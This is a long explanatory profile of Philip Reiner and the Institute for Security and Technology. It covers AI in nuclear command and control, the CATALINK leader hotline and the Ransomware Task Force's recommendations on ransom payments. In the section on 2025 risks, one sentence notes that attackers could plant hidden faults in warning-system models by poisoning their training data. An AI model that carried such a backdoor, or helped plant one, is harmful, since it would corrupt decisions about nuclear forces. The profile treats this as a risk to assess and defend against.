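# Philip Reiner: his leadership of the Institute for Security and Technology and his public views

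## Reiner's government career and the founding of the institute

Philip Reiner is a former US national security official who co-founded and runs the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank in Oakland, California, and Washington, DC. It works on nuclear risk, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. His views matter to AI policy largely because of where he works. Most of the organisations that advise the US government on security are in Washington, while the leading American AI companies cluster around San Francisco Bay. When the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced a reorganisation in September, Reiner described the institute as "one of very few policy think tanks based in the California Bay Area". Its working groups include security engineers from AI companies, retired generals and former diplomats, so Reiner's opinions can reach people who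 seldom hear from each other.

### From Raytheon to the White House

As an undergraduate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Reiner studied history and comparative religions, with a focus on East and South Asia. His master's degree, from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, is in economics and international relations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Philip Reiner*, his official biography, he also spent several years at Raytheon Space and Airborne Systems, part of a large American arms manufacturer. He worked with its units for remote sensing, vision systems and electronic warfare (finding, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios). The biography gives no dates for his degrees or his time at Raytheon.

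He then joined the Pentagon as a civil servant. According to the author note in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019), he spent almost a decade in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the civilian staff that advises the secretary of defense on strategy and relations with other countries. Reiner ended his federal service with four years "detailed" to the National Security Council staff, meaning he worked there while still employed by the Pentagon, so those four years are probably part of the decade.

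The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Its staff prepares the meetings, reconciles what the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want, and checks that they carry out the president's decisions. According to The Cipher Brief's *Philip Reiner*, he was Director for Pakistan, then Senior Advisor for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and after three years became Senior Director for South Asia, running the staff's work on the region. On 25 January 2015, the White House published a photograph of him in that last post, meeting with President Obama and National Security Advisor Susan Rice aboard Air Force One on the way to New Delhi. He must therefore have joined the council staff in about 2011.

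Part of Reiner's job was explaining American policy towards India to audiences that included India's rivals. In early February 2015, after the India trip, foreign reporters asked him whether Washington was using India to counter China. *US won't use India to contain China* (Haniffa, 2015) reported his answer that the partnership was "not necessarily to counterweight anyone". Pakistan Today's report on the same briefing, *US official says Obama and Modi discussed Pak-India dialogue re-engagement* (2015), led with the prospect of talks between India and Pakistan, and quoted Reiner as saying that the aim was "to build India up".

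In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), Reiner recalled periods of up to six months at the White House when he and his colleagues could not meet their foreign counterparts. He said that simply sitting down with them again changed the dynamic "almost immediately", and he used this to support his general claim that the ability to communicate reduces risk. This is the clearest connection he has drawn between his government work and his later projects. He also used India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours with a history of war, as an example in the interview, but he did not say that watching them led him to focus on nuclear danger, so that link remains an inference.

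### Strategic stability

The concept behind much of this is strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Suppose two states with a hundred missiles each are massing troops on a disputed border. The first state keeps all its missiles at known sites, and a surprise attack would destroy ninety-five of them. Its leaders then have a reason to launch at the first ambiguous radar warning, because waiting may leave them with five. The rival's leaders can work this out, which gives them a reason to strike first, although neither side wants a war. If the first state instead had sixty of its missiles on submarines that its rival could not find, its leaders could wait to learn whether a warning was false, and the rival would gain very little by attacking. The crisis would be far less dangerous, even with the same dispute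 and the same number of missiles.

Reiner described the same logic in the Future of Life Institute interview and called it messy, since a state must prove that it could still fight a nuclear war after being hit in order to prevent one. He tied this to the security dilemma, in which a state's attempt to make itself safer can frighten its rival into a response that leaves the first state less safe. The shortage of time makes the problem worse, and he cited a US national security adviser decades ago who had three minutes to assess a warning before taking it to the president, who would then have four.

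From this he concluded that dependable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces) reduce the pressure on a state to fire early, and may even reduce the number of weapons it needs, provided others can see that the systems are dependable. He admitted that this was counterintuitive. Where leaders cannot be sure that their systems will work, as he suggested might be so in India and Pakistan, the doubt itself is destabilising. The argument seems right but incomplete. A system that carries orders reliably will also carry an order for a first strike, and Reiner conceded that he was describing a better ability to use the weapons, so whether the system calms a rival depends on what the rival believes it is for.

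He still reasoned this way when he turned to AI. In the five-minute talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner (2025) introduced himself as a former Pentagon employee and said that uncertainty, together with a lack of transparency and credibility, had historically raised the risk of nuclear war. He named no historical cases, so the remark is better evidence of his thinking than of the history itself.

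### How Technology for Global Security became IST

IST says it was founded in 2017, but its original name, Technology for Global Security (T4GS or Tech4GS), was in use earlier. Cause IQ's *Institute for Security and Technology*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, dates the legal entity to 2015. In Palo Alto on 7 April 2016, Technology for Global Security (2016) announced a one-year competition to design a system that would let countries confidentially verify that their nuclear weapons and materials were secure. It hoped to raise $1 million in prize money. William Perry, secretary of defense under President Clinton, was to chair the judges, and the group said it was inspired by Perry and by George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state.

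That announcement quotes a co-founder, Devabhaktuni Srikrishna, an engineer who had started a wireless networking company, but does not mention Reiner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Key Advisors and Founding Allies* lists Srikrishna and three more co-founders of Technology for Global Security: the broadcaster Suzanne Saunders Shaw, the magazine publisher Chris Boskin, and Peter Carpenter, a businessman and non-profit leader. Reiner is therefore one of several founders. The group may have taken its present form in 2017, perhaps under him, but this too is a guess.

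His early title was executive director. *Philip Reiner*, a profile by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists him in that post while he was also working for a consultancy, AETOS Strategy & Advisory. In an undated appeal to donors on the philanthropy site Giving Compass, Reiner described Technology for Global Security as a non-profit start-up and a platform on which clever people could "hack on the world's most intractable problems". He argued that governments could no longer supply the solutions alone. By September 2019 he was chief executive. That month the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2019) announced a joint project with his group on future digital threats to democracy. He made much the same argument in the announcement, saying the risks were too high "for any one sector to go it alone".

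The organisation took its new name, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), on 30 July 2020. In *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), IST dated its beginnings to "four years ago" (2016) and acknowledged "utter failures" as well as successes. In 2019 it had asked its partners what they needed, and they wanted more venues they could trust, experts other than the usual ones, and someone to see projects through to the end. In response, IST organised itself into a Policy Lab for analysis, a Tech Works for building prototypes and a Network for Global Security for bringing people together.

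### Policy engineering and the gap it is meant to close

IST now calls its method "policy engineering". Its staff bring technologists and officials together, and the work must produce something others can use, such as a design, a technical standard or a set of recommendations. IST says it keeps pressing for adoption after a report is published, when an ordinary think tank might consider the project finished.

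Reiner and Wehsener wrote in 2019 that a visitor flying between California and Washington might wonder whether the two existed in "parallel universes". They argued that government no longer drives innovation as it once did, so the officials responsible for the most dangerous systems lack some of the expertise they need. Engineers, in turn, know the tools but little about the setting in which a general or a president would use them.

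Reiner gave an example in his chief executive's letter in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In July 2025 IST ran a crisis exercise in the Rocky Mountains for leaders of AI companies, former senior officials and people from civil society. As the staff added complications and pushed AI tools further into the decisions, the industry participants kept looking to the officials to use the tools and act decisively. The officials replied that industry had the experts, and that the tools were unfamiliar and could not be trusted. Reiner wrote that the staff wondered afterwards whether they had "blown our chance". Then a long-time leader at an AI company told him that the meeting had had "a profound influence on the direction of our research". This praise is weak evidence, because Reiner was writing to supporters and identified neither the person nor the research.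 His account of the failure, in which each group assumed that the other would know what to do, is more persuasive because he is unlikely to have invented it for a fundraising letter.

IST's work on ransomware attacks on schools is a smaller but complete example of its method. In 2025 it formed a coalition of thirteen national education organisations to address the problem. A $200 million federal pilot to pay for school cybersecurity had drawn far more applicants than it could fund, and there was no permanent programme to replace it. IST's staff published opinion pieces, held events, wrote a memo on the options for policymakers and in September sent formal comments to the congressional group reviewing the fund that supports school broadband. By IST's account, Congress is now considering a bill on whether the fund should also cover cybersecurity, though this has not yet protected any schools.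 IST calls this a result of its work. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Congress had already signalled that it meant to reform the fund before IST got involved.

Reiner chairs the board of the AI Trust Foundation, is an affiliate of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and sits on a council that advises the head of the US Export-Import Bank on competition with China. He has also taught cybersecurity at Berkeley. The Institute for Security and Technology's About page quotes him as wanting to "embrace the velocity" of technological change while managing the risk.

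### Who does what at IST

By 2022 IST had replaced its 2020 divisions with three programme pillars, which it kept through 2025. Future of Digital Security covered ransomware and other cybersecurity problems, Geopolitics of Technology covered digital threats to democracy and competition between the United States and China, and Innovation and Catastrophic Risk covered nuclear weapons. The organisation also grew. Cause IQ lists sixteen employees and revenue of $4.4 million for 2022, and IST reported revenue of $9.7 million and expenses of $5.7 million for 2025.

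In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology moved most of this work into two centres. Steven Kelly, who came from the FBI and the National Security Council staff, leads the strategic stability centre, which is named after Perry and Shultz. Nicholas Leiserson, a former official in the White House cyber director's office, leads the cybersecurity centre. Megan Stifel, until then chief strategy officer, became chief operating officer. AI remained a separate portfolio, although the strategic stability centre covers its nuclear side. The table is based on the announcement of these changes and the project menu in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

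| Unit | Head | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability | Steven Kelly | AI in NC3; CATALINK, a design for a crisis hotline among leaders of nuclear-armed states; US–China technology competition |
| Center for Advancing Cybersecurity | Nicholas Leiserson | Ransomware Task Force, a coalition against extortion by hackers; school cybersecurity; protection of the water systems that hospitals depend on |
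| Artificial Intelligence | No president listed | AI risk reduction, including loss of control; AI systems that improve themselves; export controls on AI chips |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Our Team* lists Reiner, Stifel, Kelly and Leiserson as its four leaders. None of them holds a title for AI. Reiner may supervise that portfolio more closely than the other two, but the missing title is weak evidence of that.

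IST's agenda is fair evidence of what Reiner thinks important, because as chief executive he helps to choose the projects, hire the people and find the money, and he also sits on the board. A particular recommendation in a report by other people is much weaker evidence of what he believes. Of the twelve reports the Institute for Security and Technology lists for 2025, Reiner's name is on two, both introductions to NC3 that he wrote with colleagues, and he is not listed first on either. Leiserson and two co-authors wrote the report on reforming the world's main catalogue of software flaws, and Michael Klein leads the work on schools. Reiner still speaks for himself on nuclear command. Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed it in *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, a podcast released on 9 September, the day before IST announced that Kelly would lead the centre responsible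 for the subject.

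## AI in nuclear command, and a hotline for nuclear crises

Reiner thinks most public argument about AI and nuclear weapons is too narrow because it focuses on whether a machine might launch them. In his February 2025 talk, he divided the work of NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision making, force direction and force management.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, defines five terms that American military doctrine uses for nuclear command and control. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Planning means preparing and revising the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision making means reviewing and consulting on whether to use them, and force direction means carrying out the decision or calling it off.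 Force management is the everyday work of training crews, maintaining weapons and moving supplies.

An AI tool could help with any of these, but some uses would be far more dangerous than others. A mechanic can catch software's mistaken prediction that a submarine's pump will last another year, but the president may have only minutes to question a false warning of incoming missiles. Presenters at a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on were also less worried about logistics and maintenance than about tools that support rapid decisions and whose output nobody has time to check.

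### The dead hand and Reiner's reply

Reiner wrote about the subject in 2019, in reply to a far more drastic proposal in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). That August, Lowther and McGiffin warned that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about fifteen, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. It would go further than the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Soviet leaders had to activate first, because it would assess the threat itself. Lowther and McGiffin also offered three other options: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on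 warning, and new weapons that would leave the adversary equally little time. They said their main concern was the shrinking response time, whichever option the government chose.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the dead hand outright within a month. Reiner and Wehsener replied in November. They also saw no need for a dead hand, but objected to people who dismissed the whole subject with "that's crazy" or "just don't". They argued that both superpowers had put the AI of the day into their early-warning systems during the Cold War and that more would follow as the old equipment was replaced, so the question was "where, to what extent, and at what risk".

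In 2019, Reiner and Wehsener forecast that more AI was inevitable, largely because contractors will probably add a technology if they can. This is plausible, but they also reported that no designer had told them of any plan to put deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI) into the systems they had in mind.

The forecast has held up fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes testimony from that year in which US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, discussed "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The government's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI directly. But Shanahan, writing in the same month as Mishra and Reiner, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The disagreement is partly about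 definitions. Mishra and Reiner count Pathfinder as an example of AI in NC3, though someone else might regard it as a neighbouring system. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America.

### How many systems, and how errors add up

Reiner and Wehsener tried to estimate how many subsystems of American NC3 could use AI. Published estimates of the total number of subsystems ranged from 107 to 240. The two identified 99 in unclassified sources and, after interviewing specialists in AI and in NC3, judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning. From these figures they concluded that "93-plus" systems could be involved. Many of the candidates handle radio signals or carry voice and data, such as equipment in submarine radio rooms.

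That figure follows only from the highest estimate, since 39% of 240 is about 94. The same share of 107 is about 42, and of the 99 systems Reiner and Wehsener examined, about 39. They could fairly have reported a range of 40 to 95. The higher end now looks more likely. Shanahan reports that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, so 107 seems low for all the services together, and Reiner and Wehsener's count also left out most space systems. The extrapolation is the weaker step. Systems that appear in public documents may differ from secret ones, and "plausible candidate" means only that experts thought something was possible, not that anyone planned it.

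They also asked what would happen to the "compounded error rate" if many subsystems relied on deep learning and passed information upwards. They did not calculate it, but a simple model shows why they were worried. Suppose that 93 subsystems each give the right answer 99% of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 93, or about 39%. The match with the other 39% is a coincidence. With 42 subsystems, the chance is about 66%. For all 93 to be right 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

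Real command systems differ from this because engineers build in redundancy. American policy requires two systems to determine independently that an attack is under way, a rule called dual phenomenology. If each system raises a false alarm once in a hundred tries, and they fail independently, both will do so only once in ten thousand. But the rule also makes a real attack more likely to go unconfirmed. If each system misses one real attack in a hundred, the chance that at least one of them misses it is about 2%.

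Shared faults undo this protection. If both warnings pass through the same AI model, or through two models that learned from the same corrupted data, one mistake can produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other, and the risk rises back towards one in a hundred. Yet shared faults would improve the 39% figure. If all 93 subsystems failed at exactly the same moments, they would all be right 99% of the time, but all wrong at once in the remaining 1%. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of danger. The number of systems that depend on the same data and models matters more. Mishra and Reiner credit Pathfinder with helping operators assess threats faster, but it combines 300 sensors in one picture, so a single fault there could mislead everyone.

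### From the 2023 exercise to the 2026 podcast

The next major work was *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report for the State Department's arms control bureau. Reiner was the last of its four authors, who ran an exercise in which officials and AI researchers advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Each round brought AI closer to the decision: first a single tool, then combined data streams, then advice to the leader, then targeting.

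The players trusted human sources more than machines. The officials tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers doubted whether the imaginary systems were realistic. The word "explainability" caused confusion because the researchers used it to mean techniques for making a model's workings visible, while the officials used it to mean having an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Some players wanted to leave doubtful systems running during the crisis to measure how well they performed.

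Shanahan fears the opposite error, automation bias, in which people under pressure trust a machine too much. The exercise does not show which error is more likely, because the authors did not measure the gap in trust and players in a seminar are under far less strain than a president with six minutes to decide. Both errors could happen in the same crisis, and the players worried that leaders might doubt a system when it was right and believe it when it was wrong.

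Wehsener and colleagues thought a full arms control treaty on AI unlikely, so they proposed confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps to reduce the risk of rivals misreading each other. The four kinds were promises to limit or renounce some uses of AI; common standards for testing and safety; better crisis communications, including hotlines; and training and the exchange of knowledge. Each could start small, as when a government begins with one official's statement that a person will take part in every launch decision, and might then work towards an agreement among several states.

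In the February 2025 talk, Reiner emphasized what could go wrong. New digital equipment gives hackers more places to attack, and AI adds weaknesses of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes how an attacker could plant a hidden fault by poisoning a model's training data, or distort a warning system's analysis once the system is in use. Reiner told his audience that asking why governments would take such risks was beside the point: "they're going to do it, so what are we going to do about it?"

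Part of his answer was a workshop in Washington that April for more than sixty officials, technical experts and people from civil society. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, Reiner and three colleagues designed four future scenarios, which differed in how much AI states used in NC3 and how far they had agreed on rules. Participants considered what each would mean for warning, targeting and advice to leaders. In the most hopeful scenario, AI is everywhere in NC3, but states have agreed that it must never recommend or change nuclear targets on its own. In another, states keep AI out of critical functions and the world is fairly stable, though some analysts suspect that AI has crept into the filtering of intelligence. The designers evidently thought that rules could matter as much as the amount of AI, but the exercise could not test this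 because they had written the stability into the scenarios.

Participants also received the primer by Mishra and Reiner, which IST published in September. It deliberately leaves out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the superintelligence that might follow. Mishra and Reiner accepted that both were possible but wanted to discuss narrower tools, such as software that recognises missile launchers in satellite images or predicts when equipment will fail. This kept the discussion close to real equipment but left a gap on general-purpose language models. Shanahan considers these a more immediate and underestimated risk, because an analyst far from NC3 might use one to write an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners with no label showing where it came from.

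In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* announced four working groups led by Mishra and funded by Longview Philanthropy, which had also paid for the workshop and primer. Reiner said in the announcement that governance and testing were not keeping up with the spread of advanced AI tools. The notes for his September 2026 podcast with Panda describe a discussion of all nine nuclear-armed states and of AI that "races ahead of a nuclear culture built on caution".

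Reiner's basic position has changed little since 2019. He expects governments to adopt AI in NC3, opposes letting it make launch decisions, and wants engineers to help decide where it is used. His focus has shifted from American radios and signal processing to AI agents and competition among all the nuclear powers. In 2019 he and Wehsener wrote of possible "generous rewards" from AI, including fewer false alarms, but he barely mentioned benefits in the 2025 talk, perhaps partly because the slot was short and the audience worked on AI safety.

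### Where others disagree

Most writing about AI in nuclear systems from outside the military is negative, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Some of Reiner's critics would pause before going further. In a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini called on China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3, lasting until they had settled on a way to assess the risks. Less risky models could go ahead, with talks on keeping people in control. The advantage is that states would learn what is safe before installing it.

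The best reply to calls for a moratorium is that nobody could verify compliance. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show which model is running inside a warning centre, and IST concluded after its workshop that no existing framework credibly verifies AI in military systems. In his 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Reiner added that if China seemed to be adopting such tools, the United States would be "almost being irresponsible" not to explore them. The verification problem is a strong objection to a moratorium that depends on trusting rivals, but a much weaker one to a promise that one state makes about its own forces. Reiner cited American restraint on anti-satellite weapons as a useful example of acting alone, and the 2023 report lists national limits on AI in NC3 among its possible measures. He and Saltini differ mainly on whether integration should pause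 while experts work out the risks.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks the whole debate is misdirected. He argues that no president or dictator would give up the most important decision of their life, and that nuclear forces have little need of AI because their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. The essay, on the site AI Frontiers, ends by recommending limits on hypersonic weapons, which shorten the time for human decisions. Singer starts from the same problem as Lowther and McGiffin but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

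Singer is probably right about ordinary conditions, but a leader who expects to be killed or cut off may think differently. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a wargame in which players who feared losing contact with their forces often wanted to automate the launch completely. Players in a short, stressful game are not heads of state, so this shows only that the temptation exists. Shanahan's objection is more serious because it applies even if Singer is right about every leader. A president can keep full authority and still base a decision on information that AI has shaped, perhaps without knowing it. This is also why Reiner looks at all five functions.

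In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to go further than Reiner has proposed. He would leave launch decisions to people but use language models to predict how an enemy might respond. For example, a model might estimate that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, China would have a 68% chance of responding with large conventional attacks and a 2% chance of launching a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among several. Peters argues that refusing to use models would be irresponsible if they can predict such things better than people.

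No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody can check whether events that a model rates at 2% happen 2% of the time. Experiments also suggest that models' answers depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reported that Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play out seven kinds of crisis and found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the simulations. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, a co-author of the 2023 report, replied that such games produce data about language models. Other researchers, also writing in War on the Rocks, ran their own games and found that models chose peaceful ways out until the researchers changed the game's objectives, though they ran each case only a few times. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*,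 substantially reduced escalation in another wargame with two simple, non-technical changes.

These results are reassuring for anyone who fears that language models are naturally warlike, but they are a problem for Peters. If a small change in the set-up can switch a model's output from war to peace, the 68% figure may reflect the set-up more than it reflects China. The 2023 exercise included an imaginary tool much like his for analysing the risk of escalation, and the players found it far more controversial than one for reducing casualties. The technical experts there sensibly suggested using such a tool to generate possibilities for people to investigate, and never to confirm what they already suspect. Peters's proposal could still work on those terms if the tool gave no percentages.

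### CATALINK

The 2023 report includes hotlines among its measures, and IST has spent years designing one. Eric Grosse, a former head of security at Google, proposed the idea at a Stanford workshop in January 2019, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020).

CATALINK would carry text messages between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. A leader would type on the Puck, a small, deliberately simple device. The Broker would then route the message over a satellite, mobile or other network. If war had destroyed those networks, the message could travel over ROCCS, a mesh network of many radio relays that pass messages along any surviving path. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* explains that governments would exchange encryption keys in person and build their own devices from a public design, so that none had to trust another's hardware.

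Existing hotlines connect two parties at a time, and some pairs of nuclear-armed states have none. In the 2022 interview, Reiner said that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the United States, Britain, France and almost certainly China would be involved, but their leaders had no secure way to confer together. He called this a "market failure", a problem that experts had known about since the 1980s but nobody had solved.

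He acknowledged that officials would be "somewhat incredulous" that a Californian non-profit wanted to give their president a device for a nuclear crisis, and that China already "won't pick up the phone". The second problem is harder because better equipment cannot make a leader answer. IST argues that CATALINK would still be useful if only some nuclear-armed states joined, and that preparing to use it could itself build trust.

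The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the project politically and financially. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* does not name any nuclear-armed state that has adopted it, and still describes the steps that will follow "once states express interest".

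## Ransomware, testimony to Congress and AI-assisted hacking

IST has had a much easier time getting its ransomware work into government than it has had with CATALINK. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell.

### How an attack makes money

Different criminals can carry out different stages of a ransomware attack. *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion* (Stifel, 2026) described a market where "initial access brokers" get into an organisation through an exposed system or a stolen password and sell that access to others. The buyers spread through the network, usually copy sensitive files, and then encrypt the originals. They can then demand one payment for the decryption key and another for keeping the stolen files private.

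At a 2021 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant said that ransom demands often start at six figures and can reach eight for large organisations. Kemba Walden, then at Microsoft, told the same hearing that ransomware gangs offer "a bit of customer service", with instructions for buying Bitcoin. Anyone can follow a Bitcoin payment from one wallet to the next, but the record doesn't show who owns the wallets, and the money crosses borders without passing through a central bank. Criminals often send it through a mixer, a service that blends many people's coins to hide the trail.

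Victims often have good reason to pay. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million a day while its records are locked and would need three weeks to restore them from backups. The gang wants $3 million for a key that would restore them within two days. Paying would cost the hospital about $5 million in total, and refusing would cost about $21 million. Carmakal said that many gangs supply working keys because their business depends on it. The payment also helps finance the next attack, but the harm from that attack will fall on someone else.

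The Atlantic Council (2022) blamed ransomware on three conditions: criminals feel safe from punishment, organisations defend themselves badly, and cryptocurrency gives the gangs a poorly regulated way to collect ransoms. Most policy proposals address one of these.

### The Ransomware Task Force

IST convened the Ransomware Task Force in late 2020, with Reiner as executive director. According to *Held for Ransom* (Stifel, 2024), more than sixty organisations took part, including government bodies from the United States, Britain and Canada, and Europol, the European Union's police agency. Reiner's briefing slides, *Combating Ransomware* (2021), also list cyber insurers and the specialists whom victims call after an attack. Reiner was one of several co-chairs of the working groups, and others came from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Rapid7.

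The groups worked from January to April 2021 and produced 48 recommendations. Their five priorities were international pressure on countries that shelter the gangs; an American campaign against the gangs, run from the White House; funds to help victims recover, with requirements to report ransom payments and consider alternatives before paying; a clear guide to preparing for an attack; and closer regulation of cryptocurrency.

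Reiner insisted that these belonged together, because a rule that looks sensible by itself can fail if another agency isn't ready for it. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2021), he gave the example of the idea that victims should clear payments with the Treasury first. That would work only if the Treasury had enough staff to answer while the victim was still under attack.

### Reiner before Congress

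On 20 July 2021, Reiner testified to the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He called ransomware an international security crisis, too large for any one organisation to handle. In his written statement, quoted in HealthITSecurity's *How Can Congress Aid Healthcare Cybersecurity, Fight Ransomware*, he argued that ransomware gangs count on disrupting essential services and that "the more desperate the victims, the more inclined they may be to pay".

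He asked Congress to require organisations to report ransom payments before making them, and to create a fund to help victims refuse to pay. He also wanted tighter rules for cryptocurrency, minimum security standards for local governments and for companies that run other firms' computer systems, and a clearer statement of what private companies may legally do to defend themselves.

When the chair asked which measures would matter most, Reiner said that organisations wanting federal grants should have to spend a set share of their own money on cybersecurity and meet a basic standard. He had not included this proposal in his opening statement. He told another member that many organisations "simply do not know that this is happening" and have no resources to prepare.

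Reiner argued for international action partly because American law has limited reach. Much of the cryptocurrency business lies outside US jurisdiction, where foreign partners could act, and criminals can move to wherever the rules are weakest, which he called "jurisdictional arbitrage". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Stopping Digital Thieves* (2021) quotes him as saying that countries and companies would have to cooperate on "a range of historically difficult tasks".

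Within the United States, Reiner wanted the National Security Council to coordinate the response because it could draw on every part of the government. Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, preferred that companies deal with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for defending networks. The two ideas are compatible, because CISA can be the companies' point of contact while the White House sets priorities. Reiner had spent four years on the council's staff, so his confidence in it is unsurprising, but the task force had reached the same view.

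He was open about what he did not know, and said that finding the weak points in the cryptocurrency system had been "a learning experience for me". He spoke mostly as someone who had brought experts together, so the transcript is a better guide to the task force's views than to his personal views.

This may be the only time Reiner has testified to Congress. No testimony by him on nuclear matters has been found. Megan Stifel, who succeeded him as the task force's executive director in late 2021, spoke for IST on ransomware in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

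### What governments adopted

By May 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) counted significant progress on 24 of the 48 recommendations. *The Ransomware Task Force Report at Five Years* (IST, 2026) still put the total at 24, with preliminary action on 20 and no action on four. Since 2024, two recommendations had advanced and two had slipped back.

| Proposal | Position in April 2026 |
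|---|---|
| International coalition | The Counter Ransomware Initiative, created in 2021, has more than 76 member states and organisations |
| Joint government task force | Created; IST also reports regular operations against gangs and their suppliers |
| Reporting of attacks and payments | Congress passed a law in 2022, but the rule that would put it into effect has stalled |
| Emergency fund | Authorised in 2021; in January 2026 the House voted to move its money into CISA's ordinary budget |
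| Security grants for state and local governments | Created, then left without funding when the money lapsed in 2025 |
| Duty to consider alternatives before paying | No known action |

IST evaluates its own work here, and a government can adopt a recommendation without having been persuaded by it. The report came out days before criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline and disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. After the attack, any administration would probably have done some of what the task force proposed.

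The best evidence of direct influence comes from outside IST. Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, at first thought that banning ransom payments was a good approach. According to CyberScoop's *A US official explains why the White House decided not to ban*, experts, including task force members, helped persuade the administration to drop the idea.

### Whether to ban ransom payments

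Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that ransoms fund the gangs' entire business. A victim who refuses alone suffers for it and barely hurts the gangs, but if every victim refused, the gangs would have to make money some other way. IBM's *CISA director says banning ransomware payments is off the table* reported that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for a ban on all such payments.

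The task force replied in 2021 that a ban on payments might not stop attacks because they cost so little. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $1 million, the gang breaks even when one victim in a hundred pays. A ban that cut the share of victims who pay from one in four to one in twenty would be very successful, but each attack would still bring in $50,000 on average.

Walden, by then a former acting national cyber director, told a 2024 hearing that a ban on ransom payments could also bankrupt small businesses and rural hospitals, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-White House cyber official says ransomware payment ban is a ways off*. Exempting hospitals would let them pay, but gangs would then know to target them. Federal investigators said in 2021 that a company that paid illegally could be blackmailed over the payment, according to Pasquali's *US Law Enforcement Seeks Mandatory Reports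 on Ransomware Attacks, Payments*.

Reiner told Congress that banning ransom payments was the only issue on which the task force could not agree on a specific recommendation. Members generally wanted less money to reach criminals, but had concluded that an immediate ban was "just bad policy". Reiner defended that conclusion because the country was "simply not ready", and described steps over a couple of years after which "maybe we can move in that direction". This is the closest he has come to stating his own position, which amounts to postponing a ban. In 2024 the task force set out 16 milestones for reducing payments and said that governments could not consider a ban for several more years.

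The case for waiting to ban ransom payments was strong in 2021, but it weakens each year without the preparations. IST sees no action on four recommendations, three of which concern what victims should do before paying, such as comparing the costs of paying and refusing. Governments could require these steps without banning payments, and until they do, postponing a ban has much the same effect as rejecting one.

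### Has the threat fallen?

In April 2026 Stifel told Congress that ransomware's threat to national security had decreased over five years. She cited figures from several independent sources. Mandiant found encryption in 31% of its cases in 2025, down from 39% in 2024, and the security company Sophos recorded a five-year low in attacks that ended in encryption. The share of victims who pay has also fallen to a record low.

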